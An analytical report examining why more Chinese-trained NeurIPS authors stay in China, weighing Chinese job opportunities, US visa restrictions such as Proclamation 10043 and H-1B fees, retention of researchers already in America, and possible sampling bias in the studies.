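Some people return for reasons unrelated to the AI industry. One researcher who had studied at MIT said on a podcast that he came back to be with his wife. He then joined Z.ai, one of China's leading AI companies.

Family and language alone can't explain the rise in retention, because they favored China just as much in 2019 as in 2025. But graduates may now give up less in their careers by choosing China for those reasons. In 2019, the MIT researcher might have had to choose between being with his wife and working at a leading lab, whereas now he can do both.

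The Economist heard something similar from early-career researchers who had recently returned from America or moved back and forth between the two countries. Some still thought America had the stronger research environment, or complained of long hours and fierce competition at China's fast-growing companies. But they said the strong job market, interesting opportunities and being close to family outweighed those drawbacks. These researchers had all moved at least once, so those who had stayed in America or never left China might give different reasons.

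Competition is hard on founders too. Guo told Bloomberg that some of his peers had given up on their startups and joined large technology companies in China that offered steady pay and plenty of computing power.

### Do ordinary graduates benefit?

China's job market for young people is poor despite the AI boom. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was 17.7 percent in September 2025, according to Caixin, and many highly educated graduates were applying for low-skilled jobs. Caixin's *China's AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025) reports that competition for jobs has intensified even within AI as more people apply. In China Daily's *Workforce rides AI wave as new roles emerge*, an employee at one company says it receives about 800 résumés for each position, only a fifth of them from students and interns. Pay packages worth millions of yuan are therefore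 poor evidence of what a typical computer science graduate can expect.

That is consistent with the case for Chinese opportunities, because the 69 percent retention rate covers only NeurIPS authors. Companies can compete fiercely for a few thousand researchers while rejecting almost everyone else. But this competition explains the rise only if it reaches enough of these authors, and the best-known labs are too small to employ most of them. Moonshot has about 300 employees, MiniMax just over 400 and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, just over 1,000, according to Caixin. Together they employ about 1,700 people, including staff who do no research, while about 10,100 Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors were working in China in 2025, by the earlier estimate.

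Large technology companies employ many more people, but universities must account for a large part of the rest, since five of the ten institutions with the most authors were Chinese universities. Academics look for doctoral places, research grants and professorships, and some government programs reach them. The Qiming Plan, which recruits researchers back to China, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), generous research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. But most of the evidence for opportunities in China is about companies, and it may not explain why so many academics stayed.

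### Can Chinese labs offer enough computing power?

American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and Sheehan and Zhuang consider access to chips a major American advantage. A researcher who wants to train the largest models could still have good reason to go to California.

The job postings show that Chinese companies are working around this shortage but still face it. Wu and colleagues found that ByteDance wanted engineers who could run its models more efficiently on chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, as well as people who knew the Chinese alternatives. The researchers' best guess is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews estimates that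 only about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on it.

The shortage therefore limits the number of Chinese jobs in large-scale training, but a dozen companies can still employ many researchers. Startups are also trying to expand their computing capacity, and MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek have all advertised for people to help build or run data centers.

Many NeurIPS authors don't work on the largest models. The Carnegie Endowment notes that research at the conference includes making models smaller and using computing power more efficiently, and a shortage of chips makes that work more valuable to Chinese companies. The United States imposed its broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, and China's retention rate rose by 12 points over the next three years. The controls may have limited that rise, but they did not prevent it.

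## The case that US barriers keep Chinese graduates away

The share of Chinese-trained researchers working in the United States fell much more than the share working in other foreign countries. Better jobs in China don't easily explain this difference, though Chinese headhunters' focus on Silicon Valley may account for some of it. The difference also suggests that the United States itself became a harder or less appealing place to go.

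Tighter visa rules, the second of Ma and Yang's likely causes, would fit this pattern. The Carnegie Endowment links to only one document for this claim, Proclamation 10043, a presidential order from 2020. Chinese graduates who want research careers in America also face several other rules. The government has tightened some of these and tried to tighten others.

### The route to an American research job

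Graduates who come for a master's degree or a doctorate usually start on an F-1 student visa. Many visiting researchers come on a J-1 exchange visa. After finishing their degree, F-1 students can work in their field for a year, and science and engineering graduates can add two more.

To stay longer, most need an H-1B, a visa for skilled workers that the employer must request. Companies enter a lottery for 85,000 of these a year, while universities can apply without entering it. The last step is permanent residence, or a green card. Congress limits how many green cards can go to people born in any one country, so Chinese applicants often wait for years.

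Someone who can't get a student visa at 22 usually doesn't reach the later steps. Brookings' *Trump’s immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership* notes that most first-generation immigrants who lead technology companies came to the United States as children or students. Restricting student visas can therefore reduce the number of Chinese researchers in American companies years later, even if the rules for workers stay the same.

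The student visa is also where the government has made the most changes. Caixin's *Tighter Visa Scrutiny Drives Chinese STEM Students to Give Up* (2025) reports that the State Department ended pandemic-era interview waivers and again requires most applicants to interview in person. The Department of Homeland Security proposed limiting students' stays to four years, instead of letting them stay as long as their course lasts. That would matter most to doctoral students, since an American doctorate in computer science often takes five or six years. The proposal would also give graduates 30 days instead of 60 to leave the country or change their status.

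Time reports that the first Trump administration proposed the same time limit in 2020 and that Joe Biden withdrew it the following year. On July 16, 2026, the department announced further restrictions on student visas. Later that month, Harvard's president, Alan Garber, argued that the changes for international students would discourage the world's best from coming to America (Powell, 2026, *Policy changes for international students threaten U.S. competitiveness*).

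### Whom Proclamation 10043 bars

On May 29, 2020, Trump (2020), in *Proclamation 10043*, suspended the entry of certain Chinese students and researchers, starting on June 1. The order applies to Chinese nationals who want an F or J visa to study or do research in the United States, unless they are coming for an undergraduate degree. It bars those who have any of the following ties to an organization in China that "implements or supports" the country's military-civil fusion strategy:

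- they receive funding from it;
- they work or study there, or do research there or on its behalf;
- they did any of these things, apart from receiving funding, in the past.

According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), military-civil fusion in China broadly means being able to use the same national resources for military or civilian purposes. The proclamation defines the strategy more narrowly, as Chinese efforts to acquire foreign technologies and divert them to the military. But it applies to anyone with a tie to an organization that supports the strategy, even if they have done no military work. It also has no time limit, so a bachelor's degree earned ten years ago from such an organization is enough.

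The proclamation exempts permanent residents, the spouses of citizens and permanent residents, and people whose entry would serve the national interest. It also exempts people whose fields, in the judgment of the Secretaries of State and Homeland Security, would not contribute to China's military-civil fusion strategy. An AI researcher would have trouble using that last exemption, because the proclamation defines the strategy as covering "critical and emerging technologies".

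The proclamation does not name any universities. It lets the Secretary of State identify the people it covers "in his or her sole discretion", and the State Department has not published its criteria, according to Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US*. Students have had to infer the criteria from refusals. In 2021, China Daily's *Students hit out at US visa refusals* described a handwritten note on one student's refusal sheet that gave the reason as "attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology". China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in making the policy look arbitrary, but Boston University also heard from students who thought consular officers had refused them because of where they earned their first degrees.

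The proclamation falls mainly on the same group that China's retention rate covers. A Harbin graduate who wants to do a doctorate in machine learning in Michigan would probably be subject to it. A Chinese student applying for a bachelor's degree there straight from school would not, and if he later published at NeurIPS, Ma and Yang would count him as American.

Trump's order remains in force until a president ends it. Biden kept enforcing it, and it was still in place in November 2026, when Ma called for its repeal.

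### How many people it has kept out

By the fall of 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA. Consular officers refused another 1,964 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2021. The government issued 90,301 F-1 visas to Chinese students that year, so the refusals equaled about 2 percent of that total. The percentage would be higher for graduate students in science and engineering, since the total includes undergraduates and people in exempt fields.

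Refusals seem to have fallen since 2021. In fiscal 2024, the State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* recorded 1,102 findings against temporary visitors under all presidential proclamations that suspend entry. Proclamation 10043 is one of these, so it accounted for at most 1,102 findings, at least 44 percent fewer than in 2021. Very few applicants got such a decision reversed. The PIE News, which covers international education, reports that 47 did so in 2021, and the State Department recorded 48 in 2024 for all the proclamations together.

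Refusals can fall without the order mattering less. Students who expect a refusal are unlikely to apply, as The PIE News notes, citing Forbes, so the official figures understate the effect. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, cites reports that the policy may affect 3,000 to 5,000 applicants a year. Because the criteria are secret, the policy may also put off students from universities the State Department doesn't object to. But the American Council on Education told The PIE News that it understood the number of graduate students affected to be small.

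It is implausible that refusals under the proclamation account for the whole rise in retention. The higher rate added 715 people to China's total in the sample, which corresponds to about 1,800 among all NeurIPS authors. At 2,000 refusals a year, more than in either 2021 or 2024, the proclamation would have turned away 10,000 people in five years. To explain the whole rise, nearly one in five of them would have had to become NeurIPS authors who work in China but would otherwise be abroad, yet the proclamation also covers students of aerospace, chemistry and many other subjects.

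If 5,000 people are affected each year, the necessary proportion drops to about one in fourteen. That is still high, but not absurd if the proclamation fell heavily on computer science. So the proclamation could be an important part of the explanation only if it has discouraged many more people than were formally refused under it, or if other barriers added to its effect.

### Prosecutions, revocations and fees

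The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018, before the proclamation, to stop "Chinese economic espionage". But according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the program in practice mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin over "research integrity", especially for failing to disclose relationships with Chinese institutions when applying for federal grants. The department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen.

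In the best-known case, federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT, on January 14, 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up. A year later, prosecutors dropped all the charges. The government retired the name "China Initiative" in early 2022 after complaints of ethnic profiling, but Xie and colleagues write that the program continued in substance.

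On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students with Communist Party connections or "studying in critical fields", as Fortune (2025) reported. AI would almost certainly count as a critical field. Party connections could cover a great many people, since the party has about 100 million members.

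Trump appeared to reverse the plan two weeks later, on June 11, when he posted on social media that Chinese students would keep their access to American universities as part of a pending trade deal, according to APS News' *Chinese students to retain visas; National Academies seeks to cut red tape* (2025). By the summer of 2026, some of his usual supporters thought he had become too welcoming. A Fox News opinion piece, *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), urged him to abandon his decision to admit large numbers of Chinese students. The United States has never had close to 600,000 Chinese students enrolled at once.

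The threatened mass revocation therefore can't be treated as a policy that was fully carried out. The threat could still have influenced students deciding where to spend five or six years on a doctorate, since they had seen how quickly the rules might change. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told WIRED that anyone who wanted to help China beat the United States at AI would start by disrupting the flow of top talent into the US. CSET summarizes her comments in *Trump’s crackdown on foreign student visas could derail critical AI research*.

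On September 19, 2025, Trump issued a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment for each new skilled worker entering the country on an H-1B visa. Compete America (2025), a coalition that lobbies for highly skilled immigration, called it a ban on educated professionals unless someone paid. The payment applies to people hired from abroad, but generally not to graduates already in the United States who switch from a student visa to an H-1B. It therefore affects an engineer whom a California company wants to recruit from Beijing much more than a Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Stanford.

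The $100,000 H-1B fee also closes a gap in Proclamation 10043, which covers only F and J visas. Someone barred as a student could do a doctorate in Britain or China and then come to America on an H-1B. Since September 2025, an employer hiring that person from abroad has faced the fee. A leading AI company may be able to afford it, as $100,000 is only a seventh of a $700,000 pay package. For a university hiring a postdoctoral researcher, the fee would usually exceed a year's salary.

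A 2026 proposal would set a slightly higher fee of $103,265. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the top Democrat on the House committee on China, had already warned that the $100,000 payment and the proposed limit on students' stays would hurt the American economy. In his letter to three cabinet secretaries, described in Bloomberg Government's *New Chinese Visas to Poach US Tech Talent, House Democrat Warns* (2025), he pointed out that China was meanwhile launching a revamped visa to attract technology workers.

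### Fewer students and fewer visas

Chinese enrollment in the United States peaked at 372,000 in the 2019–20 academic year, according to Simon's (2026) brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy. Caixin reported in September 2025 that enrollment had since fallen by nearly 100,000, or about a quarter.

These totals include undergraduates, whom Proclamation 10043 doesn't affect, and the pandemic caused part of the fall. Still, the fall extends well beyond a few thousand AI researchers. The totals don't separate students the United States turned away from those who preferred to study elsewhere.

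Visa figures reflect government decisions more directly. From May to August 2025, when most students get their visas for the autumn, the State Department issued 46 percent fewer F-1 visas to Chinese applicants than in the same months of 2017. The Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026) reports this comparison from the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that supports lower immigration. Visas for Indian students fell even more, by 60 percent, so policies aimed specifically at China can't explain the whole decline. General restrictions on foreign students probably caused much of it.

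The 46 percent decline is measured from 2017, so it covers eight years, including the pandemic and all of Biden's presidency. Some of it came before Trump returned to office. Consular officers around the world refused 41 percent of F-1 applications in 2024, a ten-year high, and the refusal rate has also reached a ten-year high under Trump, according to Caixin's *U.S. Student Visas for Chinese and Indian Nationals Plummet Under Trump* (2026). A student who missed the chance to start a doctorate in autumn 2025 would rarely have had a paper at NeurIPS that December, so the most recent decline matters more for future editions of the count.

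### Fear among scientists already in America

Visa rules affect people trying to enter the United States, but researchers already there may leave because they feel unsafe or unwelcome, even if they can legally stay. Xie and colleagues studied this among scientists of Chinese origin in all fields, using a survey and a count of departures. Their evidence ends in early 2022, so it can't explain what happened between the two most recent NeurIPS counts, but it shows how much the government's investigations frightened these scientists.

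They ran the survey between December 2021 and March 2022 for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group that scientists had formed in response to Chen's arrest. About 1,300 researchers with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities replied. The main results were:

| Response | Percent |
|---|---|
| Find it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier | 86 |
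| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72 |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65 |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61 |
| Want to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who have had one) | 45 |
| Are afraid of conducting research | 42 |
| Feel unwelcome in the United States | 35 |

When asked why they might feel unsafe, 67 percent of respondents chose government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 percent chose anti-Asian hate and violence. More fearful respondents were more likely to be considering a move abroad, even after Xie and colleagues accounted for differences such as field and seniority. Junior faculty were especially likely to be considering one.

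The survey probably exaggerates the problem. Its respondents were not a random sample, and scientists who felt strongly about the China Initiative had more reason to answer a survey for a group like the Forum. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this but found similar results in two other surveys. Thinking about leaving is also much easier than leaving, and 89 percent of respondents still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

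Xie and colleagues used the institutions listed on more than 2.3 million papers to trace scientists who had moved from America back to China. By 2018, four to five times as many junior scientists and three to four times as many experienced ones were returning each year as in 2005–2010. The increase sped up after the China Initiative began, and by 2021 returns were five to six times the 2005–2010 level, except in the life sciences.

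Most of that growth came before the Justice Department had investigated anyone under the program. China was already spending heavily on science and offering returnees good pay and prestige, so the initiative could at most have accelerated an existing trend. Even the acceleration is hard to attribute to the initiative alone, because the pandemic and a wave of anti-Asian hostility soon followed. Xie and colleagues found that 83 percent of respondents had been insulted outside work in the previous year, and that these insults made people more likely to consider leaving.

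One returnee, Song-Chun Zhu, was an important figure in AI. He directed a center for computer vision and machine learning at UCLA and announced in 2019 that he intended to return to China, where he later became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A widely shared Chinese article sarcastically thanked Trump and the China Initiative for sending scientists like him home, but that explanation came from the article's author rather than Zhu.

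More recent reporting suggests that the uncertainty has continued. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) describes how visa rules, security reviews and scrutiny of travel complicate researchers' career decisions. Caixin reported in 2025 that closer visa scrutiny was leading Chinese science students to give up on an American education. Neither report measured how many AI researchers changed their plans as a result.

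### The security case, and Ma's reply

Supporters think the restrictions are worthwhile even if the United States loses some students. In the proclamation, Trump argued that Beijing was running a well-funded campaign to acquire sensitive American technology, partly to modernize its military. He wrote that the Chinese authorities used some students, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". He considered those with links to the People's Liberation Army "at high risk of being exploited or co-opted". The White House described the proclamation as dismantling China's ability to steal technology through graduate students.

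Prosecutors had brought cases that seemed to support this. In January 2020 they announced charges against Ye Yanqing, a former Boston University student, accusing her of hiding that she was a lieutenant in the Chinese army. The same day, agents arrested Charles Lieber, the chair of Harvard's chemistry department. According to VOA, a court later sentenced him for lying about his ties to a Chinese talent program and a university in Wuhan, and for failing to report the income. Lieber is American and was not convicted of spying, so his case is better evidence of undisclosed Chinese funding than of a danger from Chinese students.

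Fortune reports that Republicans in Congress pressed Duke University to end its partnership with a Chinese university, saying the partnership had given Chinese students access to federally funded research. In 2024 they also warned that hundreds of millions of dollars in defense funding had gone to research partnerships linked to the Chinese government. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, argues in *Escalating Science and Tech Rivalry, State Department Announces Plans* (2025) that the rivalry between the two countries can no longer exclude universities.

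War on the Rocks quotes senior counterintelligence officials who acknowledge that 99.9 percent of Chinese students do not come with malicious intent. This is a weaker objection to the proclamation than it might seem, because Trump argued that Beijing could pressure or use people after they arrive, and students with no bad intentions could be vulnerable to that. A visa interview would not identify those students in advance, which is the best argument for judging applicants by their institutions.

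The drawback of that approach is that it treats a Harbin graduate who works on medical imaging much like one who works on missile guidance, unless an official grants an exemption. The Association of American Universities (AAU) and 40 other groups asked the State Department for a briefing because of reports that officials were applying the order very broadly and delaying important projects. ChinaFile's *The Right Way to Bring Chinese STEM Talent Back to the U.S* (2021) accepted that some of the first Trump administration's measures addressed real problems, including illicit technology transfer, but argued that they were often far broader than necessary.

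Ma wants the government to repeal the proclamation altogether. He argued for this in a November 2026 Washington Post article, which 凤凰网 summarized in Chinese. The article begins with Kaiming He, a Tsinghua graduate who helped write one of the most cited papers in AI while working at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Kaiming He is now a tenured professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. Ma argued that the United States should stop keeping Chinese graduate students out because its rapid progress at the frontier of AI depends heavily on top researchers from China.

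In 凤凰网's summary, Ma doesn't dispute that some students pose a risk, but focuses on what the United States gives up by excluding the rest. Supporters of the order could agree with him about Chinese talent and still think the military risk is greater. But they would also have to consider that a machine-learning student who can't enter the United States may well do the same research at a Chinese university, where the Chinese military would have easier access to it than in Michigan.

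Trump could end Proclamation 10043 without Congress. That would reopen the student route for graduates of universities like Harbin, but they would still face the other restrictions on student visas and, if an American employer hired them from abroad, the rules on H-1B fees.

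## The case that the United States still draws and keeps Chinese researchers

A smaller proportion of graduates now leave China, but most of those who do still go to the United States. In the 2025 sample, roughly 1,250 of the 1,847 Chinese-trained researchers working outside China, or 68 percent, were in the United States, compared with 73 percent in 2022.

Ma and Yang partly share this reading. In their study's online summary, they write that America and China are pulling further ahead of other countries in training and attracting top researchers. The two countries' combined share of top researchers did rise, from 73.5 to 74.8 percent, but the American share fell and the Chinese share rose. The News International took the opposite view of the same study, reporting that Silicon Valley's pull on China's best AI researchers was "fading fast".

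### Who gained and who lost

Ma and Yang report that the United States gained a net 2,145 researchers and China lost a net 1,729. Both figures compare where people earned their first degree with where they work, so someone with a first degree from Beijing and a job in Boston counts as a loss for China and a gain for the United States. The table uses the numbers in Herald Economy, except for the American total in the first row, which is calculated from the others.

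| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Took first degree there | 1,369 | 5,903 |
| Took first degree there, work elsewhere (lost) | 155 | 1,847 |
| Took first degree elsewhere, work there (gained) | 2,300 | 118 |
| Work there | 3,514 | 4,174 |
| Net flow | +2,145 | −1,729 |

About 65 percent of the researchers in the United States earned their first degree in another country, compared with fewer than 3 percent of those in China. About 1,250 researchers in the United States earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the 1,214 who earned theirs in the United States. In 2019 the American-trained group was larger, at 31 percent of the total compared with 27 percent for the Chinese-trained group, according to Sheehan and Zhuang.

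The 2025 sample is more than three times the size of the 2022 one, so comparing shares is fairer than comparing counts. America's net gain shrank from 26.6 to 20.9 percent of the sample, and China's net loss shrank from 19.2 to 16.8 percent. Both countries are still far from balance.

The net gain of 2,145 people that Ma and Yang report for the United States "in 2025" is based on where people were when Ma and Yang counted, regardless of when they moved. A professor who left Shanghai for a doctorate in 1995 and stayed in the United States adds one to the gain, as does a student who arrived last August. To measure the moves made in 2025, Ma and Yang would have needed to compare where people were at the start and end of the year.

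This method also leaves out round trips. Lin, the hypothetical Zhejiang graduate who studied in Illinois and then took a job in Beijing, counts as neither a loss nor a gain for China. If hundreds of people like her returned to China in a single year, its losses would fall, but its gains would stay at 118.

### Thirty to one

The ratio of 30 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States to one American-trained researcher in China, down from 46 to one in 2022, also compares how many researchers are in each place at a given time. Some news stories treated it as a comparison of how many people had moved in each direction. IANS wrote that only one person had "made the reverse move" for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America, and the summary line in The Straits Times similarly referred to one person making "the opposite journey".

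The mistake matters because it hides the people who returned to China. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, moved back from the United States, but the "one" in the 30-to-one ratio includes only people with American first degrees, and his is from Tsinghua.

The ratio is also high partly because China trained more than four times as many people in the sample as the United States did. About 21 percent of Chinese-trained researchers work in the United States, and about 3 percent of American-trained researchers work in China, so a Chinese-trained researcher is about seven times as likely to work in the other country as an American-trained one. In 2022 the figure was about 20 times, so the imbalance has narrowed proportionally more than the headline ratio, which fell from 46 to 30. But the 2022 sample included only about ten American-trained researchers in China. That year's headline ratio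 would have been 39 with two more of them and 58 with two fewer.

### What happened to 100 researchers

In December 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang examined whether Chinese researchers already living in America were leaving. They followed the same people over time, because counting how many researchers are in a country at a given time can't show whether individuals leave. In the sample from the 2019 conference, 100 authors had a Chinese first degree and were studying or working at an American institution that year. Sheehan and Zhuang used LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and other public sources to find where each of them was in 2025.

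| Affiliation in 2025 | Researchers |
|---|---|
| American companies | 41 |
| American universities, as professors | 40 |
| American institutions, as doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers | 6 |
| Chinese companies or universities | 10 |
| Institutions in other countries | 3 |

Eighty-seven of the 100 researchers were still at American institutions, so about 2 percent left each year. More than half of the 41 at companies worked for Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla. Three of the 87 had started their own companies in the United States.

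In Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan called America's success in keeping these people "honestly quite surprising". They had reasons to leave. In a 2021 survey that he and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government. Several Chinese engineers and researchers also said that customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices or those of people they knew. Yet the share who stayed is close to the historical norm, since around 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to America for doctorates have stayed long term. In its 2020 study, MacroPolo found that 88 percent of the Chinese-trained researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States stayed there to work and 10 percent went back to China.

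With a sample of 100, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent. Nikkei Asia reported that the 87 "were still in the US", but Sheehan and Zhuang classified institutions by the location of their headquarters. Someone who had moved to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would therefore count as staying.

A bigger limitation is that everyone in the group had reached an American institution by 2019, and more recent arrivals may behave differently. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas told Nikkei Asia that 70 percent of the AI researchers around them stay in the United States and 30 percent return to China. This is one student's impression, but a 30 percent return rate would be much higher than the one Sheehan and Zhuang found.

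Of the ten who moved to Chinese institutions, two founded startups, two took leadership roles at large technology companies that focus on AI, and five became professors at some of China's best universities. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the returnees as very high-impact. But the 87 who stayed include 40 professors, so America didn't necessarily lose its best people. A larger share of the returnees founded companies, two of ten compared with three of 87, but with so few founders the difference could be chance.

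### How the American share fell while people stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang's result is compatible with the steep fall since 2022 in the share of Chinese-trained researchers who work in the United States, because the field has grown so quickly. A country can keep almost all the researchers it already has and still lose share if most new researchers start their careers elsewhere.

On the earlier estimates of total authors, the number of Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors grew by about 8,800, from 5,900 in 2022 to 14,700 in 2025. The United States accounted for about 1,200 of the increase, or 14 percent, and China for 77 percent. Because so few of the added authors were in the United States, the American share would have fallen by a third even if every 2022 author had published again in 2025 without moving. Many of the 2022 authors had no paper in 2025, so this shows only that the share could have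 fallen without large numbers of researchers leaving the United States.

Sheehan and Zhuang reach a similar conclusion but warn that their data on it are limited. They think a larger share of talented Chinese researchers are staying in China in the first place, and they worry about what will happen to American AI if newcomers stop arriving. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of AI research in the United States.

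The many Chinese researchers already settled in the United States also make its position look stronger than researchers' current choices would justify. Experts cited by IANS cautioned that the effects of recent visa restrictions and research funding cuts may not be visible yet, because many of the researchers studied chose America years ago. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, who calls the trend "segmentation". Elite researchers and founders may still be able to move between the two countries, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder.

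Some researchers were making those decisions at the 2025 conference in San Diego, where ByteDance, Ant Group, Kuaishou and other Chinese companies had booths and hoped to recruit returnees. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering ByteDance told Nikkei Asia, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." Another, at the University of Florida, was debating whether to seek permanent residency and join an American defense company, despite feeling that the atmosphere toward China had become tense.

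### China's trouble recruiting foreigners

China has had much less success attracting researchers from other countries. Its AI boom has given local researchers good reason to stay but has yet to attract overseas scientists, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Star. Zwetsloot had already noted in *China's Approach to Tech Talent* that high-quality foreign talent had proved hard to attract, although the government's strategy was to attract foreigners as well as improve education at home and bring back Chinese people from overseas.

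The Chinese government's most prominent recent attempt to attract foreign talent is the K visa, which it launched on October 1, 2025, for young people in science and technology. Applicants don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals*. The visa seemed to contrast sharply with the H-1B, for which Trump had announced a $100,000 fee less than two weeks earlier.

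The K visa got off to a slow start. Reporters for Domino Theory's *China’s immigration policy is opening up in theory* called the Chinese consulates in Los Angeles and Tokyo, where the visa offices advised against applying for one if the applicant hoped to get to China soon. Wilde (2025), in *So… What’s Happening With China’s K-Visa?*, found in late December that the visa was still missing from the official visa application service. The announcement offered no route to permanent residence, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China Launches New Visa Program to Attract Foreign Talent* points out, and most Chinese study and work visas don't lead to it either.

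The K visa was unpopular with many people in China too. Semafor's *China’s foreign talent visa faces domestic backlash* (2025) reports that prominent influencers accused the government of inviting foreigners to take jobs when youth unemployment was high.

Money may attract researchers to China more effectively than visas. Top Chinese universities offer competitive salaries and bonuses to researchers from abroad, particularly from Asia and Africa, according to Times Higher Education's *China unveils new visa to lure young science and tech specialists*. In *Overseas scholars drawn to China's scientific clout, funding* (Teng, 2026), academics said China was becoming a popular destination even among scholars the government hadn't targeted, especially early-career scholars. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel Prize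 winner. But these accounts cover science in general, and ten departures in about six months are too few to establish a trend.

The 118 foreign-trained researchers in the 2025 sample are a poor test of the K visa, which began only two months before the conference, long after the researchers had written their papers. The figure also excludes foreigners who took their bachelor's degrees in China. A Pakistani student who takes a bachelor's degree in Wuhan and stays to do AI research would count as Chinese-trained, and so would raise China's retention rate without changing the 118. *Asian and African students flock to China for STEM degrees* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that China had 380,000 international students in the 2024–25 academic year, still fewer than before the pandemic.

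### Does China need them?

China trains 57 percent of the sample, so it needs foreigners much less than a country that trains 13 percent. Each percentage point of retention gives China 59 more researchers, so a two-point rise would add 118, as many as all its foreign-trained researchers. The rise in retention since 2022 added about 715, six times as many. Without its foreign-trained researchers, China would still have had over 500 more researchers in the sample than the United States.

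Without researchers trained abroad, the United States would have about 1,200 people in the sample instead of 3,500. Its large net gain is a sign of both its appeal and how much it would lose if foreigners stopped coming.

A Hoover Institution and Stanford study argues that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close America's talent gap with China, because China now trains many of its leading researchers itself and is winning back people who spent years at American institutions (described in Hsiao, 2026, *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*).

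Head counts can also understate the effect of a few returnees. Someone who has worked in a leading American lab knows things that don't appear in papers, such as which approaches failed and how a team organizes a large training run. Li calls this the "tacit layer" and thinks it is the knowledge that stops spreading when people stop moving. A returnee can also employ and train many others. Yang is one of the ten people who left in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, and many American startups now build on Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which The Straits Times described as ranking alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

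## Whether the rise is real or a product of the sample

China's retention rate has almost certainly risen, but the size of the rise is less certain than the figures of 57 and 69 percent suggest. Chance can explain very little of the rise. Bias is a more serious concern, because Carnegie China chose its 2025 sample differently from the way MacroPolo chose the 2022 one, and because the conference has changed.

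### Could it be luck?

The usual way to judge whether chance could explain a gap between two percentages is to calculate the gap's standard error, or how much it would typically vary across repeated samples. Herald Economy reports the numbers needed, 56.6 percent of 1,460 people in 2022 and 68.7 percent of 5,903 in 2025.

standard error = √(0.566 × 0.434 ÷ 1,460 + 0.687 × 0.313 ÷ 5,903) ≈ 0.0143

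95 percent margin = 1.96 × 0.0143 ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The true rise, measured at 12.1 points, could therefore plausibly be from about 9 to 15 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the smaller 2022 sample.

This formula treats every researcher as a separate draw, but NeurIPS authors come in groups. Co-authors often share a laboratory, so if one is in Beijing, the others probably are too. Six co-authors therefore provide less information than six unrelated people.

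Even an extreme allowance for this doesn't change the result. *China is winning the AI talent race*, The Economist's March 2026 analysis of the 2025 conference, used a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors, or between six and seven per paper. If coauthors always worked in the same country, the margin of error would be multiplied by the square root of that number, to about 7 points, which is still well below 12.

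A large sample reduces only random error. If some kinds of researcher are more likely than others to be included, adding thousands more people selected the same way doesn't remove the bias.

### The authors who are missing

In the Carnegie Endowment study, Ma and Yang left out the 15,397 authors (60 percent) whose education they could not trace, and people who moved away from China may be overrepresented in that group. A professor who has been in California for thirty years might not list a bachelor's degree from Nanjing, for example, while a doctoral student in Nanjing probably would. In that case, the 2025 sample would include too few people who left China, and the retention rate would be too high.

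The difference between the missing authors and those Ma and Yang traced would have to be very large to account for the whole rise. Suppose that 57.4 percent of the missing authors were also Chinese-trained. For the true 2025 rate to be no higher than in 2022, only about 49 percent of those Chinese-trained authors could be working in China, 20 points below the rate among the ones Ma and Yang traced.

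The Economist's sample is a good check on this because it started from randomly chosen papers rather than from complete profiles. The table compares its 2025 results with Carnegie China's, in percentages.

| | Carnegie China | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-trained researchers working in China | 68.7 | 68 |
| First degree from China | 57.4 | 51 |
| First degree from the United States | 13.3 | 12 |
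| Working in China | 40.6 | 37 |
| Working in the United States | 34.2 | 32 |
| Chinese-trained share of researchers in the United States | 36 | 35 |

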